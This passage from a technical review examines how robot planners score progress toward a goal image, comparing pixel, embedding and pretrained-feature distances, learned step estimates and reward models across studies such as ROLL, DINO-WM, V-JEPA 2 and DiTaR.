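When the robot's arm hides the object, little or none of it is visible to encode. Wang and colleagues therefore added a recurrent network to infer a hidden object's position from its position in earlier frames. They trained it by erasing part of the object in one frame and penalising any change in the embeddings of that frame and the later ones.

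The memory was tested by removing 85% of the object's pixels from a frame and finding the unoccluded frame with the most similar embedding. The puck in the matched frame averaged 3.1 centimetres from its true position without the recurrent network, 2.2 with it, and about 1 when training also included frames with erased pixels.

The main comparison was with Skew-Fit, the baseline in Han and colleagues' tests, which uses one whole-image embedding for both the policy and the reward. To keep the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues pretrained Skew-Fit's VAE on the same images as ROLL's full-image VAE. ROLL learned faster and finished closer to the goal on four of five simulated tasks, and reached a similar final result on the fifth, opening a door. Wang and colleagues measured only the object's distance from its goal, so positioning the arm earned no credit, unlike in RIG's tests.

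Skew-Fit did especially badly when the robot had to push a puck around a barrier. If the goal image showed the arm and the puck in different places, its policy moved the arm to the right place and left the puck where it was. When Wang and colleagues plotted embedding distance against the object's true distance from its goal, the object-only embedding followed the true distance much more closely in all five tasks, including the door.

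An ablation on the task with the most occlusion tested what each part contributed. Without the erased-frame training, learning was slower and much less consistent. Without the recurrent network as well, it was very poor. With both kept but the embedding computed from the whole image, the policy learned nothing. Removing the arm from the image was therefore essential, and memory mattered because the arm hid the object.

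ROLL assumes a static background, and Wang and colleagues tested it only in simulation. Its segmentation also doesn't distinguish one object from another. A mug left on the table would remain in the object-only image and, because it is larger, would affect the embedding more than the object the user cares about does.

### Encoding the difference from the goal

*Goal-Aware Prediction* (Nair, Savarese and Finn, 2020) gives the encoder both the current image $I$ and the goal image $G$, and trains the decoder to reconstruct the difference $G-I$. Anything that looks the same in both images disappears from this difference, so the embedding doesn't need to store it. The planner predicts future embeddings and scores them by their distance to the embedding of the goal image paired with itself, which represents zero difference.

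The motivation is that a planner can tolerate bad predictions of bad plans. Let $c_i$ be the true cost of action sequence $i$ and $\hat c_i$ its predicted cost, with sequence 1 the best. A planner that picks the lowest predicted cost will choose a sequence within $\varepsilon$ of the best if

$$|\hat c_1-c_1|<\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad |\hat c_i-c_i|<(c_i-c_1)-\varepsilon$$

where the second condition applies to every sequence with $c_i>c_1+\varepsilon$. In the small scene with the arm masked, suppose that the best sequence has a cost of 0, doing nothing costs 8, and another sequence also knocks over the bowl and costs 40. With $\varepsilon=2$, the prediction for the best sequence may be off by less than 2, the one for doing nothing by less than 6, and the one for hitting the bowl by less than 38.

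The result takes the cost as given. If the cost ranks arm matching above placing the object, more accurate predictions will lead the planner to the wrong state more reliably.

The model trains on 30-step stretches of random robot movement, with the last image of each stretch as the goal. The difference from the goal image shrinks towards zero as a stretch nears its end, so the images closest to the goal are the easiest to predict. In a simulated pushing task with three blocks, the researchers compared several methods' predictions for 1,000 random action sequences. Their model had the highest average error, but the lowest error on the ten sequences that came closest to the goal. When a sequence hit the wrong blocks, the model didn't predict their movement.

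Over 200 trials per task, goal-aware prediction succeeded more often than the alternatives on all four tasks: pushing one block, pushing two blocks, closing a door and opening it. The alternatives included RIG and an ordinary model that reconstructs the whole image. The lead was 10 to 20 percentage points on three of the tasks. Giving the network the goal and predicting the difference from the goal both contributed to the result on every task except closing the door. On recordings from real robots, the method lowered the prediction error on movements that reached the goal, but a version that received the goal and still predicted the whole image did equally well. That test did not measure control.

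Taking the difference removes distractors that stay where they are, but not the arm. If the arm is away from its goal pose, the difference includes 800 mismatched arm pixels and 32 object pixels, the same 25 to 1 ratio as before. The method's success on block pushing therefore doesn't show that its embedding weights the arm and the object correctly. Changes in light are worse, because a brighter room makes the difference nonzero at all 4,096 pixels. The researchers acknowledge that their model would still have to represent changing light and moving distractors, and suggest that a person might have to indicate which changes matter.

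### Planning with an estimate of the steps remaining

Embedding distances still measure how different two images look. A functional distance measures how many steps the robot would need to get from one state to the other. In the small scene, a state with the object delivered and the arm one pixel off scores 1, because the arm needs one step to reach its place. A state with the object untouched scores 10, because moving the object to its goal position takes ten steps, including the arm's trip out and back. Pixel distance gave 20 and 8 for these two states. Halfway through the push, the functional distance is 5, where pixel distance was 208, so a planner that looks five steps ahead can detect progress.

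Tian and colleagues trained a network to estimate this number from images of random robot movement and used it to score a video-prediction model's output. Their method is called MBOLD. They ran several comparisons that kept the prediction model and the planner fixed and changed only the cost:

- In simulated pushing with one or three objects, MBOLD's distance produced higher success rates than the distance between VAE embeddings on every version of the task. The VAE was the one with the small weight in the table above, so it had every reason to record the object.
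- A network trained to predict how much time separated two frames in the recordings was competitive in some versions, but worse overall. Random movement takes detours, so the elapsed time often overestimates the number of steps that the robot needs.
- On a physical arm, the learned distance opened a drawer in 8 of 10 trials and closed it in 7. Pixel error opened it in 5 and never closed it.

Among these studies, the drawer test is the cleanest comparison of a learned cost with raw pixels on a real robot. With ten trials each, the difference in opening could be chance, but the difference in closing is hard to explain that way. Tian and colleagues note that putting the arm where the goal image shows it isn't enough to close the drawer, a failure we would expect from pixel distance given how much of the image the arm fills.

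They also mapped each cost over different object positions with the arm held still. Pixel error was low near the goal, but also in a second region where the arm hid the object. The learned distance had no false minimum there and sloped more smoothly towards the goal.

MBOLD was less precise at bringing the arm itself to its goal pose, which Tian and colleagues attribute to training examples chosen to make the network attend to the objects. MBOLD's estimate of the effort of moving an object worked much better inside a planner than for choosing actions directly. With planning, the robot succeeded in 55.2% of pushes with one object and 44.8% with three. When it took the action that the same kind of network rated highest, without predicting any images, it succeeded in 19.2% and 15.6%, respectively.

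## Distances in pretrained visual features

An encoder trained on one robot's images learns to represent whatever takes up most of those images. Most current planners instead use a frozen encoder pretrained on a very large collection of photographs or videos. The hope is that this encoder already separates objects from tables and shadows, so that distances between its outputs depend more on what is in the scene than on the brightness of each pixel.

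Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware World Model for Aerial Image-Goal Navigation*, write the cost of an action sequence $A$ in a form that covers all these planners:

$$s(A)=D\bigl(F(O,A),\,\phi(G)\bigr)$$

$O$ is the robot's recent images, $F$ predicts the features of the future image, $\phi$ is the frozen encoder that computes the goal image's features, and $D$ is a distance. If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged and $D$ is the squared error, the cost is pixel distance.

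### Perceptual metrics on generated images

Some planners still predict pictures. According to Zhu and colleagues, these planners compare the predicted picture with the goal image using perceptual metrics such as LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). LPIPS passes both images through a network trained to classify photographs. Each of several layers $l$ outputs a grid of vectors, and the program scales each vector to length 1. If $\hat y^l_p$ is the scaled vector at location $p$ and $N_l$ the number of locations, the distance is

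$$d(I,G)=\sum_l\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{p}\bigl\lVert w_l\odot(\hat y^l_p(I)-\hat y^l_p(G))\bigr\rVert^2$$

The weights $w_l$ multiply each channel of the vectors. They come from people's judgements about which of two altered image patches looks more like the original.

A small change in lighting or a slight shift of a texture usually changes LPIPS much less than it changes pixel distance. But LPIPS averages over locations within each layer, so an object that covers 16 of 4,096 pixels affects only a few of the terms in the average. Fitting the weights to human judgements doesn't help, because two photographs of a table look much alike to a person even if a small block has moved between them.

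A planner that scores predicted images also needs a generator that correctly shows the result of each action. In *World-in-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested video generators inside planners on several tasks, one of which had 144 episodes where an agent had to reach the viewpoint of a goal image. A vision-language model choosing actions without a generator succeeded in 51 episodes. Adding a generator with 1.5 billion parameters raised this to 58, while one with 13 billion parameters raised it only to 52. Differences this small could be due to chance, but across their tasks they found that visual quality alone did not guarantee success, and that how well the video followed the agent's actions mattered more. Tian and colleagues similarly found that better-looking predictions sometimes made control worse in pushing and sliding tasks.

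### Patch features as a planner's cost

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, removed picture generation from planning. Their encoder is DINOv2, an earlier version of DINOv3, trained without labels, which outputs one vector for each image patch. A second network learns from stored recordings to predict the next grid from the recent grids and the robot's actions. The planner runs this network $T$ steps ahead and computes

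$$C=\lVert \hat z_T-z_g\rVert^2,\qquad z_g=\phi(G)$$

where $\hat z_T$ is the predicted grid. Only the last predicted step counts, as in the cloth planner of Hoque and colleagues.

The DINO-WM paper tests its model on six kinds of simulated task, including mazes, pushing a T-shaped block, reaching with an arm, and handling rope and loose particles. On the hardest tasks, it reports an average improvement of 45% in success over earlier models. Those models differ from DINO-WM in their encoders and prediction networks as well as in what the planner compares, so the gain can't be credited to the distance alone.

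They also trained a decoder so that people could look at the predictions, and performance dropped when its pixel error was used to train the prediction network too. The cross-entropy method found better plans than gradient descent on the same cost function. In the block-pushing task, every goal was within 25 steps of the start, so those tests provide little evidence about distant goals.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) does the same with a video encoder, trained to predict missing parts of videos. Its planning version, V-JEPA 2-AC, adds a prediction network trained on about 62 hours of recordings of a Franka arm. The recordings have no task labels and include failures as well as successes. The cost is the sum of absolute differences, or L1 distance:

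$$E=\lVert P(a_{1:T};s_k,z_k)-z_g\rVert_1$$

$P$ is the prediction network, $a_{1:T}$ the planned actions, $s_k$ the current pose of the hand and $z_k$ the features of the current image. Each image becomes a 16×16 grid of vectors with 1,408 numbers each, so the sum has 360,448 terms.

On physical arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, the planner brought the hand to within 4 centimetres of its goal in three reaching tasks, getting closer at every step. Plotted over possible hand movements, the feature distance that the planner minimized was fairly smooth, with its minimum near the correct action. Reaching suits this measure because the user wants the arm itself moved, so it helps if the arm accounts for most of the feature distance.

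For picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, the researchers supplied three goal images, which show in order the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the finished scene. The planner spends 4 steps on the first image, 10 on the second and 4 on the last. This breaks the task into stages, as described in the section on intermediate images, but the planner switches images after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the stage succeeded. If the grasp fails in the first four steps, the planner still moves on to the second image, and an empty gripper near the destination matches most of that image.

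### What the arm and background contribute

DINO-WM's cost is a sum over patches, just as pixel distance is a sum over pixels. Written out for $N$ patches, it is

$$C=\sum_{p=1}^{N}\lVert \hat z_{T,p}-z_{g,p}\rVert^2$$

Dividing by the number of terms gives a mean squared error. In the small scene, each cell of a 16×16 grid covers 4×4 pixels. The object fills one cell and the arm fills the equivalent of 25. If every covered cell differs from bare table by the same amount, a misplaced arm adds 25 times as much to the error as a misplaced object, the same ratio as for pixels.

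Features can correct for contrast, though. An encoder that recognises both a faint object and a bright one as cups may give them vectors about equally far from a table's. The faint object then affects the distance about as much as the bright one, but the arm affects it more than either.

Liu and Ding's breakdown of a DINOv3 cost, given earlier, supports this, since the robot's share was about 12 times the object's.

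The choice between squared and absolute (L1) differences also affects how much the object counts relative to the background. Suppose that, in every channel, a misplaced object changes two cells by 1.0 and the arm's movement changes 200 background cells by 0.1, because each cell's vector depends on the whole image. With squared differences, the object and the background each add 2 per channel. With absolute differences, the object still adds 2, but the background adds 20. An L1 cost therefore gives more weight to small changes spread over a large area and less to large errors in a few cells. This protects it against a single bad prediction, but it is a disadvantage when those few cells show the object.

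### When the goal is behind a wall

Even when nothing but the task-relevant item moves, a feature distance can point the wrong way. In the mazes used by Mylonas and Spyropoulos, the only moving item is a ball. They used I-JEPA, an encoder that learned by predicting the embeddings of hidden parts of photographs, and averaged the squared differences over its patches and channels:

$$c_{\text{raw}}(z,z_g)=\frac{1}{256\times1280}\sum_{i=1}^{256}\sum_{j=1}^{1280}(z_{ij}-z_{g,ij})^2$$

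This cost often guided the ball well near the goal but could favor a position just across the wall. When mapped over all permitted positions, neither the I-JEPA cost nor the DINOv2 cost consistently followed the length of the path through the doorway. In unfamiliar layouts, for pairs of positions on the far side of the wall, the I-JEPA cost ranked the position with the shorter path first only 48.5% of the time, which is about chance. Of the steps near the doorway that shortened the path, 39.2% raised the cost.

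A planner with a longer horizon could, in principle, find the detour, but it would have many more sequences to search and would face the accumulating prediction errors described earlier. Mylonas and Spyropoulos corrected the cost instead, keeping the encoder and the prediction model frozen:

1. A small network, the adapter, takes each patch vector and adds a correction to it. The correction is zero at first, so the planner starts out with the raw cost.
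2. The ball starts close to a goal, where the raw cost is useful, and the planner collects trajectories.
3. On a successful trajectory, a later image is usually closer to the goal than an earlier one. Training adjusts the adapter so that the later image has the lower cost.
4. The ball then starts from farther away, the planner uses the corrected cost, and the cycle repeats until the starting positions cover the maze.

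For an earlier image $e$, a later image $l$ and a goal $g$, the training loss is

$$L=\max\{0,\;m+c_\theta(l,g)-c_\theta(e,g)\}$$

where $c_\theta$ is the corrected cost and $m$ a required margin. If $m$ is 0.1, the earlier image costs 0.50 and the later one 0.55, the loss is 0.15. It reaches zero once the later image's cost is at least 0.1 lower. Failed trajectories also supply training pairs. The program ranks their images by how close they are, in corrected embedding distance, to successful routes to the same goal.

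The corrected cost raised success in DotWall from 54% to 98%, as the first section described. In PointMaze, where a ball has to go around a wall in a U-shaped corridor, success rose from 82% to 96%, or from 41 to 48 of 50 trials. The planner solved all 25 nearby cases in PointMaze with either cost, so the gain came from the detours, where successes rose from 16 to 23 of 25. In unfamiliar DotWall layouts, the corrected cost correctly ordered 77.1% of pairs on the far side of the wall, and the share of doorway steps that raised the cost fell to 15.6%. The planner was not run in those layouts.

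The method needs practice throughout the space and a signal that an episode succeeded, which a goal image alone doesn't provide. For DotWall, a task where only two coordinates matter, the planner collected 6,121 episodes around 12 goals. With ten starting values per coordinate, a ball on a plane has 100 starting positions, while a hand moving in three dimensions and an object sliding on a table together have 100,000. Mylonas and Spyropoulos acknowledge this problem and leave harder tasks for later work.

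### Training the predictions so that the cost ranks plans

Instead of correcting the cost, researchers can train the prediction model so that the existing cost orders plans correctly. *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* takes this approach for a mobile robot that has to reach the place shown in a photograph. Its planner averages the predicted patch vectors into one vector $u$, averages the goal's patch vectors into $v$, and computes the cosine distance

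$$c=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

This distance is zero when the two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. Averaging over the image suits navigation, because the view changes as the robot drives. It would suit object placement less well, because moving a block across a table changes which patches show the block but may hardly change the average of the patch features.

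The cross-entropy method only uses the order of the costs. The researchers therefore took the recorded actions of a real drive and added three levels of random noise to them. For each altered sequence $i$, they computed its cost $c_i$ and its average distance $d_i$ from the recorded path. For every pair in which sequence $i$ strays farther than sequence $j$, the extra loss is

$$\max(0,\;m_{ij}+c_j-c_i),\qquad m_{ij}=\max(0.02,\;0.5\,|d_i-d_j|)$$

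If the two sequences deviate by 0.4 and 0.1, the first's cost must be at least 0.15 higher than the second's. For two sequences that follow nearly the same path, the gap need only be 0.02. One drawback is that a different but equally good route to the goal also counts as a deviation.

The table compares planners on recorded drives from several types of robot, none of which the models had seen in training. It gives average errors over a six-step plan. Every planner that predicts features uses DINOv2 features.

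| Planner | Heading error (degrees) | Position error (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| NWM, which generates video frames | 14.57 | 1.04 |
| DINO-WM | 20.27 | 3.47 |
| New model without the ranking loss | 9.12 | 1.12 |
| New model with the ranking loss | 7.63 | 0.99 |
| New model with a contrastive loss instead | 13.80 | 1.58 |

DINO-WM did worse than the planner that generates video, so replacing pictures with pretrained features did not by itself improve planning. The new model overtook NWM on heading after the researchers changed how the network receives actions and trained it on its own multi-step predictions. Adding the ranking loss for only 1,000 training steps then improved both heading and position. The ranking loss also helped with DINOv3 features, but the position error of 1.17 metres was still higher than NWM's. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the distance, because the planners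 also use different prediction models and the DINO-WM baseline is the researchers' own re-implementation.

The contrastive loss failed because it pushes the predicted outcome of the recorded actions away from the outcomes of the same actions in a different order. Reordering small movements often leads to nearly the same place, so the loss separates states that should have similar costs.

The paper also plots the cost of plans near the correct one for a single pair of start and goal images. DINO-WM's cost was nearly flat, with no dip at the correct plan, while the new model's cost rose steadily with distance from it. However, NoMaD, a policy that maps images directly to actions without planning, had a position error of 0.88 metres, lower than that of any planner.

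### Parts of the scene that the planner can't predict

An outdoor robot often can't predict what it will see around a corner. If a building hides part of the view, the model's prediction of that part is uncertain, and a correct flight path gets a high cost because the prediction doesn't match the goal image. Zhu and colleagues address this for drones by leaving out of the cost the part of the mismatch that uncertainty can explain.

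Their model predicts a grid of DINOv3 features and, for each region, a few directions in which the real features could plausibly differ from the prediction. The program splits the difference from the goal at patch $i$ into a part along these directions and a remainder $e_i^\perp$. Only the remainder counts:

$$s=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\lVert e_i^\perp\rVert^2$$

Suppose a feature vector has only two numbers and the first is uncertain. One path differs from the goal by (4, 3) and another by (0, 5), so the ordinary squared distance is 25 for both. After the program removes the uncertain part, the first path's squared distance drops to 9 and the second's stays at 25, so the planner picks the first path, whose mismatch could be due to the building.

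Zhu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated flights. Given the same candidate paths, their model chose paths with lower error than four earlier models did. Adding the uncertainty step consistently improved its choices.

The same rule could cause trouble in manipulation. If the model is unsure whether a push will move a small object, the program may ignore the directions that show whether the object is at its goal position. The planner would then not favor a push that reliably works, much as with blurred pixel predictions. Zhu and colleagues tested only navigation, where large hidden regions matter more than one small object.

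### How camera position affects the features

Changing the camera's position can alter a feature vector more than changing the task does. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARVL*, examined rewards that compare an image with a written instruction. These rewards use CLIP, a network trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors, and take the cosine similarity between the two:

$$r=\frac{e_{\text{text}}\cdot e_{\text{image}}}{\lVert e_{\text{text}}\rVert\,\lVert e_{\text{image}}\rVert}$$

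One study made a two-dimensional plot of the feature vectors for images from five simulated tasks, each seen from three viewpoints. The vectors grouped by viewpoint rather than by task. The plot shows that viewpoint is one of the main things the vectors encode, though it doesn't measure how much a reward would change. The distance to a goal photograph taken from another angle would include this difference in viewpoint, just as pixel distance does after the camera moves.

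Their repair trains two encoders on 500 images from several viewpoints, one for the scene and one for the view. A decoder has to redraw a scene from a new angle by combining the scene vector of one image with the view vector of another. After this training, the scene vectors grouped by task. MARVL then keeps mainly the changes that point from the starting image's vector towards the goal image's. If $d$ is that direction and $x$ the change so far, it computes

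$$\Bigl(\alpha\frac{dd^\top}{\lVert d\rVert^2}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf I\Bigr)x$$

With $\alpha=0.75$, a change of 3 along $d$ stays 3, while a change of 4 perpendicular to $d$ shrinks to 1. This reduces noise from parts of the scene that look alike in the start and goal images. It doesn't remove the effect of an arm that has moved between the two images, because that movement is part of $d$.

The planner in *V-JEPA 2* is also sensitive to the camera's position for another reason. Its actions are hand movements measured relative to the robot's base, but it receives no information about the camera's position. The prediction network has to infer from one image whether "forward" moves the hand up, left or towards the lens. If the image doesn't show which way the base faces, the same action can move the hand in different directions in two similar images. The planner would then compare a wrong prediction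 with the goal image, even if the same camera took both images.

### Viewpoint tests on learned reward models

A learned reward model estimates from video how well a robot is doing a task, often with no goal image. Tests of these models provide the most detailed measurements of how a visual score changes when only the camera or the light changes. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares four of them. VIPER rewards video that is likely under a prediction model. Diffusion Reward uses the uncertainty of a video generator. ReWiND estimates progress from pretrained image features. DiTaR, the paper's own model, is meant to separate what matters for the task from everything else.

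DiTaR does this in two stages. An encoder first compresses a short video clip while the decoder also receives the written instruction, so the encoder mostly has to store details that the instruction leaves out. The researchers then freeze this encoder and the decoder, take the instruction away, and train another encoder to supply what is missing. Its output should therefore hold the information relevant to the task. A further network predicts this output from the preceding frames and the instruction. If $e_t$ is the squared prediction error at time $t$, the reward is

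$$r_t=\exp(-e_t)-\exp(-e_{t-4})$$

Taking the difference over four steps cancels any constant shift in the score $\exp(-e_t)$. If a new camera angle lowers the score by 0.1 in every frame, the reward stays the same.

Li and colleagues changed the camera or light in videos of successful runs and measured the size of the change in reward, in percent:

| Change to the video | DiTaR | Diffusion Reward | VIPER | ReWiND |
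|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, camera moved | 24.3 | 42.8 | 44.6 | 59.5 |
| Simulation, camera turned 8 degrees | 28.3 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 55.0 |
| Simulation, strong change in light | 19.4 | 39.3 | 49.7 | 30.1 |
| Real robot, camera moved | 4.2 | 32.3 | 10.2 | 60.8 |
| Real robot, camera turned 8 degrees | 4.3 | 34.7 | 16.1 | 30.0 |
| Real robot, strong change in light | 1.6 | 21.0 | 29.5 | 10.2 |

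DiTaR's reward changed least in every row, but it still shifted by about a quarter when the camera moved in simulation. In a separate simulator, recording the same run from a second camera changed the reward by 3.2% with DiTaR and by 18.5% with ReWiND. In one example of a robot pressing a button, zooming in by a factor of 1.25 changed the average reward by 314.1% with VIPER, 42.2% with ReWiND, 33.5% with Diffusion Reward and 1.4% with DiTaR.

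These percentages depend partly on where each reward has its zero. Suppose a reward rises from 1 to 2 during a task, and a camera change adds 0.3 to every frame. The average increases by 20%. If the reward ran from 0 to 1 instead, the same shift would increase the average by 60%. Neither shift changes which frames score higher, so a large percentage doesn't always mean the reward would mislead a robot. In the button example, VIPER's reward moved down over much of the run, while ReWiND's stayed below its original value but still rose as the task progressed.

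The researchers also trained policies with each learned reward added to a success signal and an exploration bonus. Across 12 simulated MetaWorld tasks, the success rate was 56.8% with only the signal and bonus. Adding DiTaR raised it to 94.3% and adding ReWiND to 65.2%, but VIPER lowered it to 39.9% and Diffusion Reward to 13.1%, so a poor learned reward can be worse than none. When the researchers replaced DiTaR's task encoder with one trained only to reconstruct the video features, success fell to 67.2%, which agrees with the evidence that reconstruction favours the wrong content. These experiments don't show how much of DiTaR's advantage came from its stability under camera changes, because its reward differs from the others in several ways.

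### Occlusion and more than one camera

When the arm hides the object, no distance computed from that image can recover where the object is. A second camera may show it, but combining the two views is not straightforward. *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) starts from Robometer, a pretrained model that estimates a task's progress from video on a scale from 0 to 1. On one simulated task, Robometer's estimates from the best camera correlated with true progress at 0.788. Averaging them with the worst camera's estimates lowered the correlation to 0.434, and averaging all five cameras gave 0.501.

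Averaging fails because each estimate uses only one view. If the camera blocked by the arm gives an estimate of 0.2 and the camera with a clear view gives the correct estimate of 0.8, the average is 0.5. A network that processes both images together can learn to rely on the clear one.

Tu and colleagues changed Robometer in two ways. They let the features from both cameras influence each other within each moment of the video, and they told the network where each camera stands. For each image patch, they compute the line in space that runs from the camera through that patch. If $c$ is the camera's position and $d$ the direction of the line, the patch gets six extra numbers:

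$$(d,\;c\times d)$$

These numbers help distinguish a cube stacked on another from one behind it, which can look the same from some angles. They give no information about anything the arm hides.

They trained a separate version for each of four simulated tasks and tested each one with cameras placed at angles far outside the training range. The table gives the average error in estimated progress. The new model and the averaging method both used a second, fixed camera.

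| Task | One camera, images only | Two cameras, averaged | Two cameras, processed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cube | 0.099 | 0.101 | 0.034 |
| Pushing a cube | 0.163 | 0.111 | 0.043 |
| Stacking cubes | 0.135 | 0.143 | 0.045 |
| Inserting a peg | 0.112 | 0.076 | 0.031 |

Most of the gain came from processing the views together. On the cube-picking task, a joint model without camera positions already had an error of 0.037. With a single camera, the positions mattered more, lowering the error on that task by 14% to 27%, depending on the group of test cameras.

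On a physical arm with one fixed camera and one on the wrist, the average error over three tasks fell from 0.103 with averaging to 0.081 with joint processing. These recordings contained no real failures, and the labels assumed that progress rises steadily with time. The method needs calibrated cameras, and Tu and colleagues haven't measured what happens when the calibration is wrong, for example after someone bumps a tripod. They also haven't trained a policy with the new estimates, so it isn't known whether the lower error improves robot performance.

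Training can also teach a reward model to ignore partial occlusion. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses frames from successful runs and edited copies of them. Some edits hide part of the scene, change the background, add distractors or recolour irrelevant objects, and the model learns to give these copies the same progress value as the originals. Other edits show a failure, such as a gripper that closed on nothing or picked up the wrong object, and the model learns to give these copies a negative value. Halfway through a task, the original frame and its partly hidden copy both have a value of 0.5, while the copy with the empty gripper has −0.5.

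Xu and colleagues scored how well the model's estimates ordered frames, with 1 as a perfect score. On frames with harmless edits, the score rose from 0.906 to 0.958 when the model also received a series of reference frames. These came from the unedited recording of the same run, so they showed the scene without the occlusion. A working robot has only its own earlier frames, in which the same object may be hidden. In further tests that used the robot's own history, policies trained with the full model succeeded in 71 of 80 insertions on a physical robot.
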